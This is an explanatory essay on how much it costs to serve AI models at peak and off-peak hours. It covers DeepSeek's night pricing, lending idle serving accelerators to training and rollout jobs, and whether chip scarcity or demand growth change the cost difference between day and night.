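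If DeepSeek's afternoon traffic fell, some customers might have switched to another seller instead of waiting for off-peak hours. Other companies also sell DeepSeek's models, and Doubleword's real-time price for V4-Flash was well below DeepSeek's off-peak price. Switching would reduce DeepSeek's peak demand but add to another company's.

DeepSeek could measure from its own logs how customers respond to the peak price. Under its holiday rule, it charged off-peak prices all day on Sunday 20 September and Saturday 10 October 2026, although many people in China were at work. If customers sent more automated requests between 9 am and 6 pm on those days than on ordinary working days, and fewer in the evening, the difference would be a fair estimate of how much work the peak price normally moves.

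## Can training and other deferrable work fill the quiet hours?

DeepSeek uses some of its serving machines for research and training at night. Its *Day 6*, a description of the system that served its V3 and R1 models, gives figures for the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, Beijing time. Serving used 278 servers at the peak and 226.75 on average. Each server had eight H800s, a version of NVIDIA's H100 made for the Chinese market.

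DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per accelerator-hour and charged serving only for the servers it was using at the time:

226.75 servers × 8 accelerators × 24 hours × $2 = $87,072.

If serving had paid for all 278 servers around the clock, the cost would have been 23% higher.

| One day of serving V3 and R1 | Serving pays for the servers it uses | Serving pays for 278 servers all day (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
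| Cost | $87,072 | $106,752 |
| Theoretical revenue | $562,027 | $562,027 |
| Profit as a share of cost | 545% | 426% |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 85% | 81% |

The true cost of serving depends on how much the freed servers were worth to DeepSeek's researchers. Serving left an average of 51 servers free, or 9,840 accelerator-hours over the day. If the researchers would otherwise have rented that time at $2 per accelerator-hour, serving cost $87,072. If their extra work was worth only $1 per accelerator-hour, serving cost $96,912, and the profit was 480% of cost.

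### What the profit figure leaves out

DeepSeek called the revenue theoretical because it priced every token at R1's rates. At those rates, output would have brought in about $368,000, new input $146,000 and cached input $48,000. But many requests went to the cheaper V3, the website and app were free to use, and paying customers got the night discount. DeepSeek said its actual revenue was "substantially lower" but gave no figure. It needed about 15% of the theoretical revenue to cover the $87,072, or 19% to pay for 278 servers all day.

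The $2 rent is also an assumption, and the calculation leaves out the costs of staff and of training the models. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimates that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, which it shared with the investment firm High-Flyer for trading, serving, training and research. If that is right, serving used about 22% of the H800s at its peak, and most of the company's computing went to other work even in the afternoon.

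We also can't calculate how fully DeepSeek used its serving machines, because it gives the average output per server but not the most a server could produce at the promised speed. Some capacity on the 226.75 servers was probably idle, because DeepSeek could release machines only in large blocks. Each copy of the model used to write answers ran on 18 servers, about a seventh of the average number doing that work.

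### How a machine changes jobs

A provider that lends machines overnight has to take these steps:

1. The scheduling software forecasts how many replicas the night will need, adds a safety margin and chooses the replicas to release.
2. The router stops sending them new requests, and they finish the answers in progress. This takes seconds for a chat but can take minutes for an agent's long task.
3. The serving software clears the key-value cache and frees the accelerators' memory. If the server has enough ordinary memory, it keeps a copy of the weights there.
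4. The borrowing job loads its program, its own weights and its latest checkpoint, a saved copy of its progress.
5. The job saves new checkpoints as it runs. Before demand rises in the morning, the scheduler tells it to save once more and stop.
6. The serving software confirms that the memory is free and reloads the serving model. Only then does the router send it requests.

Shi and colleagues timed parts of this handover for GLM-5.2, a large model spread over eight accelerators. Freeing the memory took about a second, except the first time after a restart, when it took 80 to 108 seconds because the software had to make a copy of the weights. Copying the weights back took 2.9 to 4.4 seconds, compared with 244 to 277 seconds for a full restart.

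A replica can crash if the steps happen in the wrong order. In one test, two replicas failed because requests reached them while they were still reloading, and a third failed because it hadn't released all its memory.

Even a slow handover of accelerators between serving and deferrable work takes up little of a night. *Optimal Scheduling of Multi-Site AI Data Centers in Day-Ahead Markets* (Zhou and Cavraro, 2026) assumes that each restarted accelerator loses 15 minutes on a training run and three minutes on a short job. Fifteen minutes is 2% of a 12-hour night but a quarter of a one-hour lull.

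### Which jobs suit borrowed machines?

The jobs best suited to quiet hours consist of many small, independent pieces. A developer evaluating a model might run it on 10,000 test questions, and losing a machine interrupts only the questions on that machine. Generating or labelling training data works the same way. *A Scalable Pipeline for LLM-Teacher Distillation Labeling* (2026) describes software in which each process claims one chunk of data at a time. If a machine becomes unavailable, each of its processes leaves at most one unfinished chunk, which the software returns to the queue after about five times the expected processing time. Small experiments are also suitable if they run on a few machines and save their progress often.

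Reinforcement learning offers much more work of this kind. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Generating each attempt, called a rollout, uses the same computation as answering a customer. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *ROSE* that rollouts took over 70% of the training time for two models on 16 H800s. Three-quarters of the rollouts finished within the first 30% of the rollout phase, so many accelerators then sat idle until the slowest rollouts finished.

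Restarting interrupted rollouts from the beginning can bias training toward short answers. Suppose a provider takes its machines back every 30 minutes. At 50 tokens a second, a 1,000-token rollout takes 20 seconds and almost always finishes, but a 100,000-token rollout takes 33 minutes and never does, so the model learns only from the shorter ones. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's V4 models, describes software that avoids this bias by recording each token as the model writes it and saving the cache when the scheduler interrupts a rollout. The model can then continue from where it stopped.

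DeepSeek has since made interruptions less disruptive for agents, whose rollouts also involve running programs and editing files. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) reports that, starting with V4.1, DeepSeek moved the software that controls each agent off the interruptible GPU machines. When a training job loses its GPUs, the agent's files and progress remain, and the job can reconnect later. The paper describes DeepSeek's training jobs as "routinely preempted to improve utilization" but doesn't report how often customers' requests are the reason.

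A large synchronised training run is poorly suited to filling the quiet hours. Its accelerators process different data and combine their results after every step, so none can continue if one is missing. Suppose 500 accelerators are added to a run of 10,000 for a 12-hour night, and the whole run has to stop for 15 minutes whenever its size changes. The extra machines provide 6,000 accelerator-hours, but the original 10,000 lose about 5,000 accelerator-hours during the evening and morning stops. Researchers may also have to adjust the training settings when the number of machines changes. Zhou and Cavraro therefore keep large runs at one site in their model.

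### Lending whole machines

Companies were lending serving machines to training before chatbots became popular. *Lyra* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied ByteDance, which had about 4,000 GPUs for serving. The share handling at least one request ranged from 42% in the quietest hours to 95% at the peak. Training jobs on a separate cluster waited more than 50 minutes on average to start. The paper's system, also called Lyra, lent whole servers to those jobs. When the servers were needed for serving again, Lyra first took machines from jobs that could continue with fewer, then chose servers whose return would interrupt the fewest jobs.

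In a simulation of 15 days and over 50,000 jobs, Lyra cut the average wait to start by a factor of 1.53 and the average completion time by a factor of 1.48, and raised GPU use by up to 25%. Most of these jobs were far smaller than today's large training runs. Many of ByteDance's jobs also saved no checkpoints. *Aryl* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the Lyra paper, notes that such a job loses all its progress when it loses its machine.

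Shi and colleagues' system, ModelLess, applies the idea to language models that receive few requests. It lends a replica's accelerators after a set time without a request. A short wait frees more time but interrupts the borrower more often, as their week of data from Ant Group shows:

| Idle time before lending | Share of accelerator time freed | Recalls per accelerator per day | Median length of a loan |
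|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 52.6% | 194 | 29 seconds |
| 1 minute | 47.8% | 99 | 62 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 37.1% | 16 | 4.8 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 26.7% | 2.8 | 29 minutes |

These shares don't account for latency limits. Waiting five minutes instead of one loses about a fifth of the freed time but avoids five-sixths of the recalls. Most loans are short, but with a one-minute wait, stretches of over an hour made up 59% of the freed time.

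With this many recalls, the treatment of unfinished requests matters a great deal. ModelLess can save a request's cache in the server's ordinary memory and restore it later, which is much faster than processing the text again:

| Length of one request | Restoring the saved cache | Processing the text again |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 0.01 s | 0.5 s |
| 32,000 tokens | 0.1 s | 6 s |
| 128,000 tokens | 0.4 s | 62 s |

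The whole pause and restart still takes five or six seconds for a single request, most of it spent moving the weights. In a four-hour test on one server, pausing requests produced 22% more deferrable output for the same accelerator time than cancelling and repeating them. Lending the hardware to deferrable work kept it computing for 51.5% of the test, compared with 1.0% for the interactive service alone.

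As a result, interactive customers sometimes waited a long time. The median time to the first token was 0.18 seconds, but about 12% of requests waited more than two seconds, and the slowest 1% waited more than ten. Some customers would accept such delays from a rarely used model, but they would probably be too long for a popular chat service. The test also had only 336 interactive requests in four hours, and the researchers ran each method once.

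### Sharing the same accelerators

Demand can surge within seconds, faster than even ModelLess can return a machine. Gao and colleagues' system, ROSE, therefore keeps the serving model and the rollout model loaded on the same accelerators. Before each step, it checks how much time remains before a customer's next token is due. If the limit is 50 milliseconds between tokens, the last token appeared 10 milliseconds ago and the next will take 20 milliseconds to compute, ROSE can run rollouts for the remaining 20 milliseconds.

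ROSE also reserves some memory for serving, for example 20% of the total. When customers' requests start to use this reserve, ROSE immediately halves the memory for rollouts and moves the affected rollouts to other machines.

In tests with up to 64 serving GPUs, training ran 1.3 to 3.3 times as fast as with a fixed set of machines, and the service met its 99th-percentile latency limits. Part of the gain came from having more hardware, because one job with 16 GPUs of its own could borrow 16 more, and another with 48 could borrow 64. But the provider already had the borrowed machines, so the gain was real if they would otherwise have been underused.

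The amount of spare capacity in real fleets is less certain. Gao and colleagues replayed a day of real requests on eight H800 GPUs and found that, on average, 18.9% of the GPUs' computing units and 14.3% of their memory were in use. They chose a small model and set the number of GPUs themselves, so these figures are weak evidence about production fleets.

Sharing takes memory away from customers' requests even when it doesn't slow them down. Shi and colleagues calculate that GLM-5.2, with 373 gigabytes of weights, would take up a third of the memory on each of eight 141-gigabyte accelerators. That leaves less room for the cache, so batches are smaller and serving costs more at busy times. Lending whole machines avoids this but responds more slowly. Sharing therefore suits smaller borrowed models and sudden bursts, while lending suits large models and long quiet periods.

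### Mixing customers' requests

Deferrable requests for the same model are easier to add, because they don't need another set of weights. A replica can fill its batch with them whenever the interactive requests leave room. *HyGen* (2025) presents a system that predicts how long each batch will take and limits the deferrable work so that interactive users still get the speed they were promised. Its total output was up to 3.87 times that of a system serving only interactive requests, and up to 84.3% of what a system serving only deferrable requests produced.

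Separating interactive work from deferrable work can increase total output at quiet times. The illustrative provider with eight replicas of Zhu's medium model has to serve 40 million interactive tokens an hour at night.

| Night-time arrangement (illustrative) | Deferrable tokens per hour |
|---|---|
| All eight replicas mix both kinds of work at 50 tokens a second | 80 million |
| Three replicas serve interactive work and five run large deferrable batches | 113 million |

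Separation gives 41% more deferrable output because the five replicas don't have to maintain interactive speed. But the three interactive replicas would run at 89% of their capacity, which leaves little room for a burst of traffic. A provider could keep four replicas for interactive work at night and mix in deferrable requests during the day, when every replica has some interactive traffic and the gaps are short.

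### Different chips, slow links and cheap power

Lending serving hardware to training jobs works best when both use the same hardware, as at DeepSeek. ByteDance mainly used NVIDIA's V100s for training and weaker T4s for serving, and at most 21% of its training jobs could run on any type of GPU. A provider that buys specialised chips to make serving cheaper may therefore have fewer jobs to run on them at night.

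Network links are also a problem, particularly for reinforcement learning, because the model's weights change after every training step. Gao and colleagues found that sending a full set of weights to a serving cluster took up to 145 seconds, even over a fast link. More than 95% of the weights stayed the same between steps, so ROSE sends only the changes, which took at most 20 seconds over a much slower link. A training cluster that borrows machines can also end up waiting for rollouts. *RLBoost* (2025), which runs rollouts on machines that their owner can reclaim, therefore adjusts how much work it sends out.

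Electricity prices rarely justify delaying training, because accelerators cost so much more than their power. A provider can also save power by capping each accelerator's draw, but this slows the accelerators down, so the provider needs more of them. In Zhou and Cavraro's model, a serving load that needs 1,250 uncapped accelerators needs 1,543 when each is limited to 46% of its rated power.

The cap saves about 85 kilowatts by their figures, or roughly $3 an hour at their average electricity price. Renting the 293 extra accelerators at $2 an hour each would cost $586 an hour. Capping therefore makes sense at night, if those accelerators would otherwise be idle, but a provider that relied on it at the peak would need a larger fleet.

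### Is there enough deferrable work?

The illustrative provider could produce 640 million to 900 million deferrable tokens in an eight-hour night, depending on how it arranged its replicas. At 40 cents per million, half the interactive price, these tokens would bring in $256 to $362, or 27% to 38% of the fleet's daily cost of $960. But to sell that many, the provider would need deferrable demand equal to at least 41% of its interactive demand.

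Few companies have published how much of their work can wait. In the Microsoft traffic described earlier, non-interactive requests came at a lower rate than interactive ones. Zhou and Cavraro cite a study of 155,410 GPUs in which work that operators could interrupt to save power averaged only about 6% of the sites' power use. That study measured how flexibly the sites could adjust their power use for the electricity grid, so it may have excluded work that operators could move to the night with enough notice.

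A company that only serves other developers' models depends on customers for deferrable work, while a company that develops its own models can also supply that work itself. Anthropic's accounts suggest that serving paying customers took at most about a quarter of its computing expense in early 2026. But much of the rest may have gone to large training runs that can't use chips available only at night.

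Whether deferrable work reduces the number of machines a provider needs depends on how much of that work it has. The two-period provider from earlier needs 100 accelerators by day and 40 by night, which leaves 720 idle accelerator-hours each night. Suppose this provider also has research that can run at any hour.

| Research, accelerator-hours a day (illustrative) | Accelerators needed with separate fleets | Accelerators needed with one shared fleet |
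|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 720 | 130 | 100 |
| 1,440 | 160 | 130 |

With 720 hours of research, sharing saves 30 accelerators, or $1,800 a day at a daily cost of $60 each. The daytime peak still determines the size of the shared fleet, and an extra hour of daytime serving costs $5, as before.

With 1,440 hours, the shared fleet is busy day and night, so its size depends on the total amount of work. If customers need one more accelerator for the 12 daytime hours, the provider adds only half an accelerator on average. That half supplies six of the extra daytime hours, and research frees the other six by moving to the night, when it uses the added half. The extra daytime hour therefore costs $2.50, the same as an hour at night. This works only if the research can stop every morning. A training run that holds its machines day and night makes the fleet larger without filling any of the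 720 idle hours.

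## Does the peak still set the cost when chips are scarce at all hours?

If a laboratory can always use another accelerator for research, serving a customer at three in the morning makes an experiment wait. The request then has an opportunity cost, which is whatever that experiment was worth. By this argument, nights looked cheap in the earlier examples only because the provider's machines would otherwise have sat idle. For a company that is short of chips around the clock, serving a customer would cost as much at night as in the afternoon.

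The objection is correct for a laboratory with enough research of the right kind. For everyone else, how strong it is depends on how much a spare accelerator-hour at night is worth.

### What is a spare night hour worth?

Let v be that value in dollars. The two-period fleet uses 100 accelerators for 12 daytime hours and 40 for 12 nighttime hours. One more accelerator costs $60 a day. If it does research worth v an hour at night, it earns back 12v, and daytime customers have to cover the rest. Ignoring energy, each extra daytime hour costs

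(60 − 12v) ÷ 12 = 5 − v.

An extra hour of serving at night costs v, because it takes an accelerator away from research.

| Value of a spare night hour, v (illustrative) | Cost of a daytime hour | Cost of a night hour | Daytime share of the cost of serving | Daily saving if work for 10 accelerators moves to the night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $5.00 | $0 | 100% | $600 |
| $1.00 | $4.00 | $1.00 | 91% | $360 |
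| $2.00 | $3.00 | $2.00 | 79% | $120 |
| $2.50 | $2.50 | $2.50 | 71% | $0 |

When a spare hour is worth $2.50, an accelerator-hour costs the same at any time of day, so daytime customers account for 71% of the cost only because they use 71% of the accelerator-hours. The value of a spare hour, v, has a larger effect when the peak is shorter, because each added machine has more spare hours. If the peak lasts four hours, a peak hour costs 15 − 5v dollars, which is $15 when spare hours are worthless and $10 when they are worth $1 each.

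The formula fails when research is worth more than $2.50 an hour. If research were worth $3 an hour, a machine used only for research would earn $72 a day and cost $60, so the laboratory should buy more machines until it runs out of projects worth that much. If it cannot get more machines, it will want to run research during the day too, and each hour a machine spends serving customers then costs $3 in lost research, whatever the time of day.

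Here v is the value of the last spare hour, which can be far below the average. Suppose the laboratory's research can fill 50 of the 60 accelerators that are idle at night. Those 50 do a lot of useful work, but v is still zero because ten accelerators remain unused, and one more would also sit unused.

### Who has a use for the night?

Large laboratories have the most computing work besides inference. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and spending, estimates in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training. According to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, media reports indicate that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to work other than inference or training runs.

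The kind of research also matters, because a large synchronised training run gains little from machines that are unavailable during the day. Epoch AI finds that final training runs, which produce the released models, use a small part of research computing. It estimates their share at about 12% for the Chinese developer MiniMax, excluding its video models, with a range of 6% to 24%. OpenAI's share was similar. Much of the remainder is probably experiments and data generation, some of which can stop and restart, so a large laboratory's v is probably well above zero.

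An off-peak chip-hour could be worth less than its full hourly cost for two reasons. First, a laboratory may not control all the machines that serve its models. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of Anthropic's computing in 2025 ran Claude on the platforms of cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, and notes that a developer may be unable to move such capacity to research. Second, researchers work mostly by day, and an experiment that finishes at 4 pm may be worth more to them than one that finishes at 4 am. If so, research demand also peaks during the day, and daytime capacity still costs more.

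Research agents could make chip capacity at night more valuable. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. Agents can run on replicas already loaded for customers, so a laboratory could give them idle capacity without the handover a training job needs. But the figure does not measure how much of this work happens at night.

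A company that only serves models has to sell its spare hours. On Zhu's medium model, an accelerator running large deferrable batches produces about 11 million tokens an hour, which would bring in about $4.50 at half the interactive price. A company that could sell unlimited tokens at that price would buy machines just for deferrable work. In practice it runs out of customers, and one more idle machine is then worth nothing. It could cut its price to attract more work, and each accelerator would still bring in $2.50 an hour at 22 cents per million tokens, or $1 at 9 cents. Zhu notes that quoted prices in resale markets for inference capacity are well below list, so spare capacity has some value, but less than its owners' price lists imply.

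The company keeps some machines free for bursts, and it can fill them only with work that it can interrupt. Without such work, as *Stranded Compute in AI Inference Workloads* (2026) notes, those machines earn nothing.

A single business with its own machines usually has the lowest v, because its employees go home and it has no research programme or batch service. Patil recommends that such a business put several users on one machine, run fewer replicas or switch to a shared service that charges by use, since a more accurate cost estimate would not reduce the cost of an idle machine.

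Some businesses do have a second use for their machines. The mobile operator that Gemmi and colleagues modelled could sell language-model inference when phone traffic is low. Phone traffic peaks in the morning, when demand for language models is lowest, and falls in the evening, when that demand peaks. But between 14:00 and 18:00, both uses need the machines. The operator's v is positive for most of the day, and its extra capacity costs the most during those four hours.

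### How scarce were chips in 2025 and 2026?

In March 2025, OpenAI's new image generator brought ChatGPT a million new users in an hour. *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over*, an article in the investment newsletter UncoverAlpha, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted borrowing computing capacity from the research division and slowing the release of new features. The opportunity cost of serving those users was some of OpenAI's research. But the research machines also served as spare capacity for the surge, so OpenAI needed fewer machines than if it had kept a separate reserve.

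By early 2026, demand was outrunning supply more widely. *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here* reports that weekly token use on OpenRouter quadrupled between January and March. It also says that Amazon blamed "capacity constraints" for limiting its growth, and that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was passing up opportunities because it lacked computing power. In February, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, listed power, land and supply chains as constraints, according to Tunguz's *What if we run out of capacity*. On 2 April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the year's expected investment by the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion and said even this would not meet full demand.

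Companies have some reason to talk up shortages, since a shortage of capacity sounds better to investors than a shortage of customers. Rents are harder to talk up. A one-year rental of an H100 cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and fell to a little over $2 during 2024, by Epoch AI's account. In 2026 the trend reversed:

- In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put that year's rise in GPU-hour prices at about 30%.
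- On 1 October, the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand rates for four NVIDIA GPU models by 17% to 21%, as reported by Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*.
- In mid-October, an index of actual H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

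In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* described demand for AI chips as still outstripping supply. But The Information reported unsold servers and falling rents, so the shortage was probably uneven across chips and sellers.

Rent usually covers a machine at all hours, so it reflects the combined value of days and nights and can rise without nights becoming more expensive. If the rent in the two-period fleet rose from $2.50 to $3 an hour, a daytime hour would cost 6 − v dollars, where v is the value of a spare night hour. With v still at $1, the daytime cost would rise from $4 to $5 and the night cost would stay at $1. Scarcity makes the two costs equal only if v rises as high as the rent.

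How providers treat their customers is better evidence on this point. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) noted that Anthropic had reduced quotas during peak hours and encouraged use at other times. Anthropic was short of chips and had a large research programme, as in the case the objection describes. If an accelerator-hour had been equally valuable to it at all times, it would have had no reason to treat peak hours differently.

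DeepSeek's prices also suggest a v between the two extremes. It uses serving machines for research at night, so its v is above zero, but it charges twice as much at peak as off-peak. In the two-period fleet, a daytime hour costs twice as much as a night hour when 5 − v = 2v, or v = $1.67. The comparison is rough because DeepSeek's peak is shorter than 12 hours and its prices may not follow its costs.

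### Does growth matter more than the daily peak?

Providers order capacity years ahead, so much of their spending may be for customers they do not have yet. According to company figures quoted by Epoch AI, OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Allowing for better chips, its computing power grew about fourfold a year. Anthropic's compute spending has also grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

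The daily cycle is small compared with growth this fast. If demand on the two-period fleet grew fourfold a year, in about eight months the nights would be as busy as the days are now.

Forecast errors can therefore cost as much as idle nights. Suppose the provider expects demand to quadruple and orders 400 accelerators, but demand only triples, to 300 by day and 120 by night. If it has no other use for its spare machines, its daily bill divides as follows:

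| Use of the 400 accelerators (illustrative) | Accelerator-hours a day | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 5,040 | $12,600 |
| Idle at night because demand falls | 2,160 | $5,400 |
| Idle at all hours because the forecast was too high | 2,400 | $6,000 |
| Total | 9,600 | $24,000 |

While the surplus lasts, an extra daytime request costs the provider only electricity. If demand keeps tripling every year, it will fill the surplus in about three months, and the daytime peak will again determine when the provider needs another machine.

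Ordering too little is also expensive. Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, recounts that Amodei criticised rivals in December 2025 for "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks, and said in February 2026 that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some others. Anthropic's annual revenue rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. By April, OpenAI was telling investors in a memo that Anthropic was short of computing power, with 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 against OpenAI's 1.9 (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI is a competitor, but Anthropic's later spending on expensive short-term capacity supports the memo's main point. Kim concludes that Altman was right to order more; if growth had been slower that year, Amodei could have looked right instead.

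Growth explains much of why providers spend so much on machines and why they can misjudge the amount. But the peak still affects how many machines a given amount of growth requires, because added demand at night can run on idle machines. A provider that forecasts only next year's total tokens therefore does not know how many accelerators to order.

An AI laboratory that buys chips also has to forecast how much computing its own research will need. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) finds that the largest laboratories are planning infrastructure that costs far more than their current profits, so current customers' peak demand cannot explain orders of that size. Such a laboratory may buy some machines only for research, and it would still have to pay for them if customer demand became perfectly even.

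### Does heavier work per request matter more?

Requests also take more computing than they used to. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models' answers to benchmark questions were growing longer, and agents send long histories with each call. To estimate how much this matters, Epoch's *Is a compute crunch coming?* models all the GB200 and GB300 chips that NVIDIA had sold by the end of 2025, about 3.4 million, serving Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, at 35 or more tokens a second per user. It calculates the time needed for arithmetic and for reading memory, then adjusts the results to match 111 real test runs.

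| Prompt length, with a 1,000-token answer | Estimated output of all the chips, tokens per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

A prompt 16 times as long cuts output by a factor of 40. The estimate assumes that each request is a single exchange with nothing cached. The coding agents in the TraceLab study took about 96% of their input from the cache, so the increase in work for a typical agent call is probably much smaller. But an agent may make hundreds of calls to finish one task.

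If every request took three times as much work, the two-period fleet would need 300 accelerators by day and 120 by night. Its daily bill would rise from $6,000 to $18,000 for the same number of requests. The load factor would stay at 70%, and with v at zero, an extra accelerator-hour would still cost $5 by day and nothing at night. Heavier requests can therefore raise the bill far more than any change in the daily cycle, without changing the difference between the daytime and nighttime cost of an extra hour.

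Reasoning and agents would change the difference between peak and off-peak demand if the extra work came at particular hours. Reasoning that lengthens every chat adds the most work when people chat most, while agents left running overnight would use machines that are otherwise idle.

### How fast does supply move?

Scarcity could ease quickly or get worse. On 29 October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had been doubling every nine months since 2024, or growing about 2.5-fold a year. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. The slowdown may partly be a lull between chip generations, since NVIDIA had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July, according to Epoch AI.

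Epoch AI estimated on 18 November 2026 that the capacity to serve agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power. The estimate of serving capacity also accounts for memory and the links between chips. Memory is especially important for agents because they have long histories.

In May, Epoch AI had estimated that serving capacity was growing about 3.4-fold a year and token use about tenfold. At those rates, demand would triple relative to supply every year. But the token counts combine large and small models, and a provider can serve several times as many tokens from the same chips by moving easy requests to a smaller model. Epoch AI was warning about where the trends were heading, and it also calculated in May that the existing chips could have served all the world's tokens with a model like Kimi K2.6 if prompts were short or of medium length.

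Forecasts of capacity are just as uncertain. In October, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimated that the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents running at once.

None of these estimates measures how busy the chips are, and v can change well before a contract ends. A laboratory might sign a five-year lease at $2.50 an hour when it has enough good research to use its spare chips every night. If new machines then arrive faster than its researchers find uses for them, v could fall to $1 within two years. The rent would stay the same, but serving a customer at night would become cheaper, and an extra hour at the daytime peak would cost $4 instead of $2.50.
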